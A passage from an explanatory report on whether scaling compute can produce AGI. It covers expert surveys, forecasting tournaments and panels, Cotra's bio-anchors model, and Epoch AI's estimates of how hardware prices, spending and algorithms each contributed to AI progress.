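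A clearer claim that scaling is enough dates from 2022. *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for building AGI out of systems of cooperating AI agents, quotes DeepMind researchers who wrote that year that scaling data, compute and parameters could produce an agent capable of many tasks and easily adapted to more. That is still somewhat weaker than claiming that scaling could produce a machine that can do everything a person can. The paper also quotes Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, who wrote in 2023 that language models had already achieved the most important parts of AGI. Norvig later contributed to the AGI chapter of AAAI's report, so its contributors included at least one prominent optimist.

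Spending is in some ways better evidence of belief than statements, because a company loses money if it is wrong. Microsoft, for example, committed to spending $80 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025. But data centres also run finished models for paying customers, and a company might build them for that purpose without expecting AGI.

A company might also invest in scaling even if its executives agree with the 76% that it will probably fail. Suppose AGI would be worth $10 trillion to the company that built it. Spending $80 billion would then be worthwhile if it raised the company's chance of success by more than 0.8 percentage points. The spending is therefore strong evidence that companies find compute useful, but only weak evidence that they think it is sufficient.

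Russell offered a less flattering explanation. He told Live Science that the companies had invested too much to admit a mistake. They would have to leave the market for several years while still owing their investors a return, he said, so "all they can do is double down". If he is right, each further round of spending is weaker evidence of what the companies believe. But he was guessing at their motives, and a company whose customers use its models heavily has to buy chips anyway.

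Both sides stand to gain if people believe them. Fortune notes that predictions of early AGI help to justify the hundreds of billions of dollars going into hardware and energy. On the other side, Brodsky's article on why AI needs more than scale appeared on the website of IBM, which is not competing to train the largest models and may benefit if customers decide they don't need them. Academics, who made up two-thirds of AAAI's respondents, mostly can't afford to train such models either, and many would gain if funders became more interested in other approaches. These interests are a reason to give more weight to each side's arguments than to its confidence, though they don't make either side insincere.

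### The sceptics' arguments

Yann LeCun's scepticism is harder to attribute to commercial interest. He was chief AI scientist at Meta, which develops large models, when he told AFP in February 2025 that human-level AI would not come from "just scaling up LLMs". Fortune presents the AAAI result as support for him. Most of the 76% would probably agree with him, but his claim was narrower than theirs because he was talking only about LLMs and they were judging all current approaches. The word "just" also leaves open the possibility that scaling is part of the answer.

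Russell gave Live Science a technical reason to doubt that scaling is enough. He said current approaches all involve training large feedforward circuits, in which information passes from input to output without looping back. He thinks these circuits have to be enormous to represent some concepts even approximately, and that they then work like a "glorified lookup table", which needs vast amounts of data and still has gaps. As an example, he said ordinary human players can easily beat Go programs that are supposed to be superhuman.

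If that is right, more compute makes the table bigger without supplying the concept. This is a good argument that more compute isn't enough, but a weaker argument that it doesn't help, because a bigger table could have fewer gaps. The argument also applies less neatly to models that write out their reasoning. Each pass through such a network may be feedforward, but the model processes its earlier output before continuing, which creates a kind of loop. Nobody has shown that this loop overcomes the limits Russell describes.

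*Position* accepts that scaling works but objects that its returns are shrinking. Suppose that every tenfold increase in compute cuts a model's errors by 10%. Halving the errors would then take between six and seven tenfold increases, or roughly four million times as much compute. Scaling would keep reducing errors, but developers would run out of money long before eliminating them. Shrinking returns also make hardware prices matter more, since each improvement would cost ten times as much as the last.

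Training data may also run short. Live Science cites projections that developers will probably use up the supply of human-made data by the end of the decade, and warns that models trained on AI-generated data could deteriorate. Extra chips would then be less useful unless developers found something else to train models on.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus relies more on the results so far. In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (2025), he wrote that investors had put about half a trillion dollars into the idea that more data and more chips would lead to AGI, and that pure scaling had failed to produce it. It had indeed not produced AGI by February 2025, but a critic could have said much the same about neural networks and object recognition in 2011, one year before the network from Toronto won its contest. Failure so far is stronger evidence against scaling if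 progress has also stopped, and several sceptics believed in early 2025 that it had.

### Progress since early 2025

That belief has not held up well. In the weeks after the survey came out, Live Science reported that scores on AI tests had levelled off and that OpenAI's rumoured GPT-5 had never appeared. OpenAI released GPT-5 that August, and AI systems have improved greatly since the survey. Henry Kautz, who chaired the report's chapter on factuality, had told Gizmodo that even AI researchers underestimate the best systems, because perception lags "about a year or two behind the technology". If he is right, some respondents may have been judging systems from 2023.

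The improvement still doesn't show that the majority was wrong, because developers changed their methods as well as using more compute. One important change was the spread of reasoning models, which learn to work through a problem at length before answering. To train them, developers give a language model many problems with answers that a computer can check, and adjust the model to make the kind of working that led to correct answers more likely. This approach uses compute during training and again with every question, since longer answers take more computation. According to Landymore, OpenAI's researchers claimed that the extra thinking time improved performance as much as an enormous amount of scaling would have. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, thought the approach "unlikely to be a silver bullet".

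Whether reasoning models count as "scaling up current approaches" depends on how a respondent understood the phrase. AAAI's report cites the January 2025 paper on DeepSeek's reasoning model and describes research on such models as active. A respondent who knew that work could have counted it as a current approach. If so, later progress with reasoning models is evidence against the majority view. Another respondent might have understood scaling as training ever larger versions of GPT-4 on ever more text. On that reading, the turn to reasoning models may confirm that the older approach was reaching its limits. Russell seems to have had a similar reading in mind when he said that the benefits of scaling "in the conventional sense" had plateaued.

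Landymore and Live Science both noted that a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek rivalled expensive American ones at a reported fraction of the cost, and presented this as a setback for scaling. DeepSeek's result did weaken the idea that the biggest budget always wins, but more efficient methods and more hardware can add to each other. If a new method gives the same performance for a tenth of the compute, a company that already owns a huge data centre can use it there to train a much more capable model, provided that the method still works at that size.

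### What would count for or against the majority

The clearest evidence against the majority's view would be a system that met an agreed standard for AGI using more compute and data but only methods already in use in March 2025. The majority would look right if systems built with those methods stopped improving well below human level even as they grew larger, or if the first AGI depended on a method that came later.

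Developers could test for such dependence by training a second system with the same compute but without the later method. This would be extremely expensive at full size, so they would probably compare small versions, which can mislead because some methods, such as the Transformer, help more as systems grow. If there is still no AGI in 2030, that will be only modest support for the majority's view, since nobody asked respondents about 2030 and developers may still have room to scale.

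People would also have to agree on what AGI is, and press articles on the survey already differ. Landymore defines it as an AI that matches or surpasses human cognition, while Live Science defines it by the ability to learn as well as a person or better. Large commercial interests now depend on the definition. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* describes an October 2025 agreement under which Microsoft keeps special access to OpenAI's technology until OpenAI says it has reached AGI, a claim that an independent panel of experts would have to verify. The panel could confirm the claim without settling whether scaling had been enough.

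If the first AGI depended on a new method, the 76% would have been right, but that would not settle how much hardware mattered. Its inventors might have found the method only because they had enough hardware to run ten thousand failed experiments.

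## Forecasting panels that put numbers on computing power

AAAI's respondents called it "unlikely" that scaling would produce AGI but gave no date or percentage, so no later event could prove any of them wrong. Forecasting panels ask for answers they can check later. An organiser might ask what a given amount of computing will cost at the end of 2024, then look up the price in 2025 and score each forecast. Panel members usually also explain their forecasts in writing, and some panels bring the same people back for further rounds.

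The further rounds matter because ordinary surveys mostly reach different people each time. AI Impacts' date for a 50% chance of HLMI moved by 13 years between 2022 and 2023, and some of that change could have come from who answered. Panels return to the same people, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests that comparing each member's new forecast with the old one may help to separate real changes of mind from noise. But panels tend to be small, and their organisers choose the members.

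The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the two main panels on AI and computing. It invites specialists and superforecasters, who have a strong record of accuracy but usually no special knowledge of AI. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, defines superforecasters as people who finished in the top 2% in any year of a four-year forecasting tournament run by an American intelligence research agency, or who have been very accurate on a public forecasting site.

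### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, ending a month before the release of ChatGPT. The 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on threats to humanity such as pandemics, nuclear war and AI. FRI put them in teams and gave them incentives to forecast accurately and to write arguments that improved other people's forecasts. By 2025, FRI could score 38 of the 172 questions. Its paper *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that participants generally underestimated AI progress on those 38. More questions are due to be scored in 2030.

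Three of the questions concerned how much computing AI developers could afford and how much they would need:

- What will be the lowest retail price of a processor's capacity to do a billion operations per second, at the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050?
- How much will the developers of the largest AI experiment spend on compute, by the same dates?
- How much less computation will it take to train a network to recognise images, compared with AlexNet, by the end of 2024 and 2030? (AlexNet is the Toronto network that won the 2012 contest.)

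*XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, which Hadshar wrote with FRI, puts the answers into a model that turns such numbers into dates for very powerful AI. It focuses on the 31 or 32 superforecasters who answered each question, because only five or six AI specialists did. These forecasts therefore come from skilled generalists and are weak evidence of what AI researchers thought.

### How Cotra's model works

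Ajeya Cotra built the model in 2020 at the funding organisation Open Philanthropy. It estimates when a developer could afford the computation to train "transformative AI" (TAI), meaning AI that profoundly changes the world economy, and uses that as the date TAI arrives. The calculation has five steps.

1. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train TAI with the methods of 2020. Nobody knows this number, so she used comparisons from biology: the computing power of a human brain, the computation in one human lifetime, the amount of information in the human genome, and the computation in the whole of evolution. The result is a wide spread of possible requirements, each with a probability.
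2. She reduced the requirement every year to allow for better algorithms.
3. She forecast how many operations a dollar would buy in each year.
4. She forecast how much a developer would be willing to spend on a single training run.
5. She multiplied the dollars by the operations per dollar and compared the product with the spread of requirements.

Suppose a developer could afford 10^30 operations in some year, and 30% of the probability distribution lies at or below that number. Under the model, there is then a 30% chance that enough compute for TAI is available by that year.

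This model is built so that cheaper computing brings TAI closer, so its results are not evidence that hardware matters. It is useful for working out how much a given belief about prices or budgets should change the predicted date, if the rest of the model is right.

Cotra's forecasts and the superforecasters' differed a lot.

| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per dollar | 3.8 × 10^18 in 2025 | 7 × 10^17 in 2024 |
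| Time for the price of compute to halve | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Cost of the most expensive training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
| Time for spending on that run to double | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Time for better algorithms to halve the requirement | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |

Multiplying the starting values gives about 3.8 × 10^27 affordable operations in 2025 for Cotra's developer and about 2.5 × 10^25 in 2024 for the superforecasters' developer, roughly 150 times fewer. Over the next ten years, falling prices and rising budgets would multiply the affordable amount by 256 at Cotra's rates but only by about 12 at the superforecasters'. The superforecasters were more optimistic about algorithms, which makes up part of the difference. If their rate of algorithmic progress lasted for ten years, the requirement would fall about 76-fold, compared with 7-fold to 32-fold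 for Cotra.

Some of the disagreement arises because the forecasters answered different questions. FRI asked for retail prices, while Cotra assumed that big companies pay a half to a third of retail, which accounts for most of the gap in operations per dollar. The superforecasters' figure for algorithmic progress covers only image recognition, and Cotra expected faster progress on such a narrow, well-defined task than towards TAI. She also called her hardware prices the least robust numbers in her report and said she had spent the least time on algorithms.

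The disagreement about spending was more fundamental. Cotra based her forecast on what companies could afford. She reasoned that by 2040 a company could raise hundreds of billions of dollars to build TAI and spend about $100 billion of it on the final training run. In the long run, she capped spending at about 1% of the output of the largest national economy, which is comparable to the Manhattan and Apollo projects. Many superforecasters instead started with what developers were already spending, which they put at about $10 million, and applied a modest multiplier. Their doubling time of 8.4 years implies that the largest run in 2050 would cost only about $300 million, the same amount Cotra conservatively forecast for 2025.

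The teams argued that spending would grow so little because companies such as Meta and Google were cutting costs, training data for language models looked scarce, and cheaper chips and better algorithms would reduce the need to spend. One team also calculated that if OpenAI's trend in training compute continued, training would cost $200 billion by 2023 or 2024, more than even the biggest companies could pay. The team was right that this trend could not last, but spending could still grow very fast after falling below it, and the median superforecaster expected growth to nearly stop.

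### What the superforecasters' numbers implied

Hadshar ran the model with the superforecasters' median inputs, and also with the most aggressive and most conservative values the group considered plausible (the medians of their 5th and 95th percentile forecasts).

| Inputs | TAI compute available by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Implied median date for TAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's best guess | 8% | 46% | 78% | 2050 (she later changed it to 2040) |
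| Superforecasters, most aggressive | 6% | 32% | 71% | About 2065 |
| **Superforecasters, median** | 3% | 20% | 60% | About 2090 |
| Superforecasters, most conservative | 1% | 7% | 31% | After 2100 |

The median inputs also gave about 35% by 2070. In the model, most of the 40-year gap between 2050 and 2090 comes from how fast compute prices fall and how fast companies' willingness to spend on compute rises, with spending the largest single cause.

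All these dates depend on the requirement in step 1, which FRI did not ask about. With no change in algorithms, developers would need about nine years to afford ten times as much computation at the superforecasters' rates for prices and spending, and about four years at Cotra's. If Cotra set the requirement a thousand times too high or too low, the date would therefore be wrong by 12 to 27 years. Hadshar notes that even the superforecasters' inputs are compatible with TAI arriving very soon if the requirement is low enough.

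### Why their direct answers were later

After the tournament, FRI asked the superforecasters directly about TAI, which it defined as world economic growth of more than 15% in a single year. Their median probability for this by 2070 was 3.75%, about a ninth of what Cotra's model produced from their own inputs. They gave a 3% probability to growth that fast by 2100, whereas the model gave 60%.

Part of the gap may come from the definition of TAI. A superforecaster could expect AI to replace human labour without expecting the economy to grow by 15% a year, perhaps because laws or a shortage of materials would slow growth. The group gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, which is more than three times its figure for TAI but still well below 35%. AGI here means cheap AI that can fully substitute for human workers or that has an equally profound effect.

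The superforecasters probably also doubted the model, since Hadshar judges from their comments that they would be unlikely to accept its assumptions. The model calculates when enough compute will be affordable, but someone may still have to invent the right program. If the superforecasters accepted Cotra's requirement and thought TAI impossible without that much compute, their answers would imply only an 11% chance (3.75 ÷ 35) of TAI by 2070 if that compute is available by then. The figure for AGI would be 37%. On this reading, they resemble John McCarthy, who saw missing ideas as the obstacle.

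But they might have doubted Cotra's estimate of how much compute TAI needs. A superforecaster who thought it needed a million times more would also have given TAI a low probability. That person, who would see hardware as the main obstacle, and someone in McCarthy's position, who would see it as a minor one, could both answer 3.75%. FRI didn't ask how much compute TAI would need or how likely TAI would be once that compute existed, so the figures alone don't show which view was more common.

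Another possible explanation is that the forecasters were inconsistent. Any year of 15% growth before 2070 is also a year before 2100, so the superforecasters should not have given a lower probability for 2100 (3%) than for 2070 (3.75%). The experts made a bigger mistake of the same kind, giving 16% for 2070 and 10% for 2100. About 26% of superforecasters also gave AGI at least an even chance of arriving by 2070, yet about 38% agreed that it would arrive by the end of 2072. Two extra years can hardly explain the difference. Superforecasters may have answered less carefully when asked whether they agreed than when asked for a percentage.

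These slips make the direct answers less trustworthy, but they are too small to explain the difference between 3.75% and 35%. Hadshar also checked whether the two sets of numbers came from different people. The model gave the same 35% and 60% when she used only the superforecasters who had completed the later survey.

The spending forecasts may also have been low because the superforecasters doubted that TAI was near. Cotra assumed that the prospect of building a transformative system would motivate companies to spend. Someone who expects AI to remain an ordinary business will expect ordinary budgets. A few forecasters imagined an economic explosion driven by AI, and they expected almost unlimited spending. If doubts about TAI did lower the spending forecasts, the model's 35% already includes some of the superforecasters' scepticism, which makes their much lower direct answers more striking.

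The gap between the superforecasters' direct answers and the results from their inputs was wider in Epoch AI's Direct Approach model, released in 2023. This model estimates the compute requirement from the measured relationship between compute and performance instead of from biology. Hadshar ran it with the tournament's forecasts for spending and algorithms, and the superforecasters' inputs gave a 53% chance of TAI by 2070 and a median date of 2065. Epoch's default inputs gave 2036, although they only extend past trends and do not represent the overall view of Epoch's staff. The gap therefore does not depend on Cotra's biological comparisons. Both models assume that TAI follows once developers can afford enough compute, so someone who rejects that assumption has reason to reject both results.

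### Which of the inputs reality has overtaken

Two of the superforecasters' inputs were out of date within a year. They expected the most expensive training run to cost $35 million by the end of 2024, but Epoch estimated that one had already cost $60 million by 2023. If spending grew from there at 91% a year, the top of Epoch's range, it would pass the superforecasters' implied 2050 figure of $300 million by about 2026. At 34%, the bottom of the range, it would do so by about 2029. Operations per dollar had also exceeded both Cotra's forecast and the superforecasters' by 2023. Cotra's forecast was closer, and the actual value was outside the superforecasters' 90% range.

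Astral Codex Ten's retrospective *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that Cotra's forecast was close on both spending and operations per dollar. Spending had at first seemed to fall short. Cotra said in 2022 that a billion-dollar run by 2025 had become less likely, and Epoch's $60 million was still far below that. Her large error was in algorithms, whose efficiency she expected to improve by about 30% a year. The retrospective gives an actual rate of about 200%. At that rate, the computing power needed for a given result halves in less than eight months, compared with about two and a half years at the rate she expected.

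The superforecasters' halving time of 1.6 years corresponds to an efficiency gain of about 54% a year. Their forecast was also too slow, but less so than Cotra's, even though their question was about a narrower task. Algorithmic progress was the only input they forecast more aggressively than she did. Researchers improved efficiency while building ever larger models, but many of those who made low forecasts had assumed that researchers would lose interest in efficiency as they did so.

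Putting the later figures into the model would bring its date forward considerably, but the new date would still depend on the model's estimate of how much compute AGI needs. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, a reply to the retrospective, objects that this estimate is the hard part and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. It adds that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo kept the rest of her approach but replaced the biological comparisons with his own estimates. The compute requirement is the model's weakest point because, unlike prices and budgets, which can be checked every year, it can't be checked until someone builds the system.

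### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

With its current panel, FRI asks about AI far more often. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025) describes 339 experts from industry, academia and policy who make forecasts every month. FRI plans to run the panel, known as LEAP, for three years and also puts the same questions to superforecasters and members of the public.

FRI asked about AGI timelines in its eighth wave of questions, in April and May 2026. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms 90% of human professionals on at least 90% of the valuable non-physical tasks. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

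| | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists | 80% | 80% |
| Median date, if that happens | 2050 | 2047 |

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the experts give a 25% chance that AGI arrives by 2039 and a 75% chance that it arrives by 2065, assuming it arrives before 2100.

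The 2050 date applies only to the 80% of cases in which AGI arrives this century, so the year by which the typical expert gives AGI an even chance is later. Multiplying the medians gives an overall chance of about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which passes 50% in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because medians from separate questions don't combine exactly. The late 2050s is still about ten years later than AI Impacts' 2047 for HLMI, even though HLMI must also do physical tasks and be cheaper than people.

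The question is also about what panelists will agree on. Someone who thinks AGI will exist in 2045 might give a later date because they expect colleagues to be slow to admit it. Questions of this type are easy to misreport. FRI corrected both its first LEAP report and the launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, after readers found an error in how it had presented one.

As with HLMI, the definition includes a cost limit, so hardware prices directly affect whether a system meets it. If the first capable system cost 50 times as much as human labour, its running cost would have to fall tenfold to meet the limit. At the rate Barnett cites for AI chips, a fall that large would take almost nine years through cheaper hardware alone, though better algorithms could shorten the wait.

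The same wave included a question on which factors would enable or block AGI by 2040. This is the closest either of FRI's panels has come to asking what is holding back human-level AI. FRI's article on the wave mentions the question but gives no results, so it doesn't rank chips, energy or compute against ideas and data.

Other LEAP forecasts indirectly show how much hardware the panel expects. The fourth wave, in November and December 2025, was about AI's effect on AI research. Panelists forecast the total power capacity of the world's data centres that draw at least 100 megawatts. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the International Energy Agency had put this at 36 gigawatts for 2024. The median expert expected 92 gigawatts by the end of 2030, the median superforecaster 86, and the public 83.

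The experts' figure amounts to growth of about 17% a year and lies in the upper half of the agency's projection of 62 to 108 gigawatts. The panel evidently did not expect a lack of power or money to halt construction before 2030. In an earlier wave, the median expert also expected AI to use 7% of America's electricity by 2030, about seven times its share at the time. Capacity is an imperfect measure of compute, because newer chips do more work with the same electricity and data centres are also used for work other than AI.

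FRI designed the fourth wave to examine whether AI-driven research could lead to an explosion of AI capabilities. The wave's summary includes no forecast of whether compute would be a bottleneck for this. Panelists' written explanations show that people can make the same forecast for very different reasons. Some attributed the data-centre boom to a financial bubble, while others expected AI agents to bring companies much more revenue without extra staff. If a bubble burst, AI developers could run short of money for chips, whereas rising revenue could pay for even more chips.

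The forecasts suggest that the median expert expects far more hardware by 2030 but sees only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. The experts might think that ideas are the main obstacle, or that AGI needs vastly more compute than 92 gigawatts can supply. FRI could find out by asking panelists when they would expect AGI if capacity reached 60 gigawatts by 2030, and when they would expect it if capacity reached 120. The difference between the answers would be the panel's estimate of how much the extra hardware would change the date.

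LEAP's repeated waves would show whether that estimate changed. FRI has already used them to track opinions about AI's overall impact by 2040, on a scale where electricity is level 8 and agriculture is level 9. Among people who answered in both mid-2025 and spring 2026, the average forecast rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. Nearly three-quarters of the participants moved by no more than one level. The rise came from people changing their forecasts, but the scale doesn't record whether new hardware, new methods or something else prompted the changes.

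### Compute as a limit in the METR pilot

In a small 2025 study, METR and FRI put conditional questions of this kind to eight experts and ten superforecasters. They asked whether AI systems that could do AI research would make AI progress at least three times as fast. They measured progress by "effective compute", which combines increases in computing power with improvements in algorithms. If a new model uses twice the compute of an old one, and its algorithms need half as much compute for the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold.

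Participants estimated the chance that, before 2029, effective compute would grow as much in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median was 20% for experts and 8% for superforecasters. Both groups thought growth in physical compute was unlikely to speed up significantly. They thought the part of AI development most likely to accelerate rapidly was improvements made after a model's main training, such as teaching it to reason at length. METR points out that even keeping up the current pace requires investment that may be unsustainable.

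If growth in physical compute doesn't speed up, all the extra progress has to come from algorithms. Astral Codex Ten's retrospective gives annual growth of 3.6 times for compute and 3.0 times for algorithmic efficiency. At those rates, if compute keeps growing as before, algorithms would have to improve more than five times as fast to triple the overall pace. On the stricter estimates of research bottlenecks discussed earlier, even unlimited research labour could only about double the speed of progress if compute stayed fixed. A participant who accepted those estimates would have good reason to think a threefold acceleration very unlikely, however capable the AI researchers were.

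Participants also gave forecasts on the assumption that AI systems had outperformed people on month-long, open-ended research projects. The superforecasters' median then rose from 8% to 18%, and the experts' from 20% to 20.5%, so both groups still thought the acceleration would probably not happen by 2029. A shortage of compute for experiments could be one reason, but METR's summary doesn't separate it from others, such as the short time available.

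Eight experts are too few to represent the field, and only five of them had a relevant advanced degree or research experience in machine learning. METR also saw signs that some participants understood the definitions differently. A larger version could vary the supply of chips as well as the ability of the AI systems, to test directly how much of the acceleration depends on compute.

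## What measurements say about hardware, spending and algorithms

METR's forecasters worked with effective compute, which counts computing power and algorithms together. Epoch AI tracks the parts separately, and its figures offer a check on what survey respondents said about hardware. This check works only if it treats cheaper computation, developers' increased spending on it, and more efficient algorithms as separate trends.

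### Cheaper chips and bigger budgets

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 (with a 90% range of four- to sixfold), or roughly 10,000-fold in total. Epoch estimated the training compute of the largest models in each period and fitted an exponential trend.

Epoch AI measures price-performance by adding up the computing performance of 24 types of AI chip sold in each quarter and dividing it by what buyers paid, adjusted for inflation. Between the start of 2023 and the end of 2025, performance per dollar grew by about 49% a year, with a 90% range of 36% to 66%. It barely rose until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to a new generation of Nvidia chips. The calculation uses peak speeds from specification sheets, and performance on real workloads can differ a lot.

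The new rate is higher than the factor of 1.3 a year that Barnett took from earlier Epoch work. AI Impacts told its 2016 respondents that prices had fallen 20-fold in ten years. That means computation per dollar grew by a factor of about 1.35 a year, which is between the other two rates.

Spending has grown much faster than either. Epoch AI's dashboard shows training costs rising 3.5-fold a year, up from two- to threefold in its 2024 version, *Machine Learning Trends*. Multiplying 3.5 by 1.49 gives 5.2, close to the fivefold growth in compute, so the figures are fairly consistent even though they cover different years.

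Growth rates multiply, so people usually compare their contributions on a log scale, where multiplication becomes addition. The logarithm of 1.49 is about a quarter of the logarithm of 5, so cheaper chips account for about a quarter of the growth in training compute and higher spending for about three-quarters. With Epoch's range for price-performance, the chips' share could be anywhere from 19% to 31%.

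A second calculation by Epoch AI splits the growth by physical cause, using models released since 2018. Each year, chips became 1.41 times as fast, developers used 1.69 times as many of them, and training runs lasted 1.53 times as long. Faster chips accounted for about 27% of the growth on a log scale. The rest came from using more chips for longer, which mostly costs money. The match with the first calculation is partly luck, because faster chips also cost more. For example, Nvidia's GB300 is about 200 times as powerful as its P100 from 2016 and costs about 5.5 times as much.

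Most of the recent growth in training compute came from spending, which the AI Impacts hardware question leaves out. If developers had kept their real budgets in the decade that respondents were asked to imagine, they would have ended it with a quarter of the compute they actually had. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. At that pace, compute quadruples in ten to twelve months, so the largest models would have been about a year behind. On a log scale, they would have missed about a tenth of the decade's growth in compute, whereas the median respondent expected 50% or 60% of AI progress to be lost.

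The respondents could still have been right, for instance if they counted progress in proportion to compute. Many also worked outside the few companies whose budgets rose sharply, and a laboratory with a flat budget can get more compute only when prices fall. Prices also affect budgets. Investors might never have paid for huge training runs if small ones had not first become cheap enough to show that the methods worked, and growth rates do not measure how large that effect was.

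AI Impacts' separate question about funding doesn't fill the gap. It asked respondents to imagine half as much money over the decade, which is a small change when training budgets grow 3.5-fold a year and so double in less than seven months.

Prices will matter more if spending slows. If budgets stopped growing while chips kept improving at 49% a year, a tenfold increase in training compute would take almost six years instead of about 17 months. According to Epoch's dashboard, growth in the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has already slowed from a peak of roughly sixfold a year in 2023 to about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

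### How fast algorithms improve

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by the compute a developer needs to reach a fixed level of performance, so a threefold gain means the same performance takes a third of the compute. Anson Ho, who led two of the main studies, reviews the estimates in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). Some researchers pick a score, find the models that reached it with the least compute, and draw a trend line through those compute figures over time. Others fit a statistical model that relates performance to compute and release date.

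In the best-known estimate, Ho and colleagues (2024) found that efficiency improved about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. The estimate covers only pre-training, the main phase in which a language model learns from large amounts of text. After a data update, its 95% range is 1.5-fold to 64-fold. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* concluded from that study that algorithms had mattered less than compute over the decade.

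Later estimates are mostly higher. In 2025 Ho and colleagues used a different method and got about 6-fold a year, with ranges from 2-fold to 50-fold across model families. Two other methods in the same study gave 10-fold and 20-fold. Ho's current guess, which includes training done after pre-training, is 10-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2-fold and 50-fold. He warns that this guess might change from one day to the next.

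Some sources still give estimates close to the older figure. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that the price of a given benchmark performance had fallen five- to tenfold a year for the best models. When they looked only at open models and removed the effect of cheaper hardware, the fall was about threefold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists this result beside Ho's 2024 estimate and a guess of about fourfold by Dario Amodei. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the first figure is about the price of running finished models, the second is about training them, and the third is one executive's guess.

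All of these numbers are based on little data, because companies often keep their training compute secret and tests soon become too easy for new models to allow comparisons over long periods. In an extreme example from Ho, GPT-5 came out about a month after the rival model Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the compute. If that rate continued for twelve months, the compute needed for the same performance would fall by a factor of 5^12, or more than 200 million. The statistical models also have problems. Ho's model assumed that all laboratories had equally good software at any given time, and Parker Whitfill has argued that this could make the estimated growth up to nine times too fast.

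The highest figures are for catch-up progress, meaning how quickly developers can match a performance that someone else has already reached. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looks at models from 2023 to 2025. For each level on an index of capabilities, it fits a line through the models that reached that level with the least compute. The median slope is a 16-fold gain a year, and a subjectively weighted average is about 60-fold. The post's overall estimate for the following year is 20-fold, with an 80% range of 2-fold to 200-fold.

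Catching up is easier partly because developers can train a new model on the outputs of a stronger one, a technique called distillation. Ho's example is DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the teacher's training compute. The 3% doesn't include the compute used to train the teacher. Fast catch-up progress is therefore much better evidence of how soon smaller companies will match today's best systems than of when anyone will build human-level AI, because distillation requires a stronger model that already exists.

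### Dividing the credit

The calculation that split compute growth between prices and spending can also split growth in effective compute between compute and algorithms. Compute's share is the logarithm of its annual growth factor divided by the sum of the logarithms for compute and algorithms. If compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms improve threefold, compute's share is 1.61 ÷ (1.61 + 1.10), or 59%. If algorithms improve sixfold, it falls to 47%.

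| Estimate of algorithmic progress | Gain per year | Range | Share of all compute | Share of cheaper chips alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 | 59% | 15% |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6-fold | 2 to 50 | 47% | 12% |
| Ho's own guess, 2026 | 10-fold | 2 to 50 | 41% | 10% |
| MIRI, 2025 (catch-up progress) | 20-fold | 2 to 200 | 35% | 9% |

The last row probably overstates how much algorithms contribute at the frontier, because it includes gains from copying stronger models. Even the first row is very uncertain, since its range puts compute's share anywhere from 28% to 80%.

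Forecasters who have done the same calculation tend to attribute about half of progress to software. In *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*, Eli Lifland's best guess was that algorithms improved 6.3-fold a year while compute grew 4.5-fold, which puts software's share at 55%. He also reports an informal estimate of about 50% from Ho.

These figures give good support to survey respondents who rank hardware among the main causes of progress, if "hardware" means all the computing power developers used. The support is much weaker if the word means falling hardware prices, which is how AI Impacts worded its question.

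These shares break growth into parts, but they can't show what would have happened without the extra compute. Suppose researchers found a more efficient algorithm only because they had enough compute to run a thousand experiments. The calculation attributes the whole gain to algorithms, even though the gain wouldn't have happened with less compute.

### Algorithms that need scale

Algorithms can depend on compute in at least two ways. Researchers may need compute to find or test an idea, and developers may need it for the idea to help much. There is better evidence about the second kind of dependence.

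*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* traced most of the estimated efficiency gains to the Transformer and a better balance between model size and data. The researchers first took a small modern Transformer, undid its improvements one at a time, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same performance. Most of the improvements had each cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All of them together, including the move to the Transformer from an older design called the LSTM, cut it by a factor of 7.9. The separate savings multiply to 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap.

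That is far below the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues estimated for 2012 to 2023. To look for the rest, the researchers trained LSTMs and Transformers of several sizes. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. The researchers extended these trends to 2023 training budgets, included the other improvements, and estimated a total gain of about 3,360-fold.

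The researchers estimate that a decade of algorithmic progress gave perhaps a 20-fold gain at 10^16 operations, a tiny amount of computation by current standards. Moore's law alone gives about a 32-fold gain over ten years. Someone with a small machine may therefore have gained more from hardware than from algorithms. A company at the frontier gained far more from algorithms, but only because it could afford to use them at scale.

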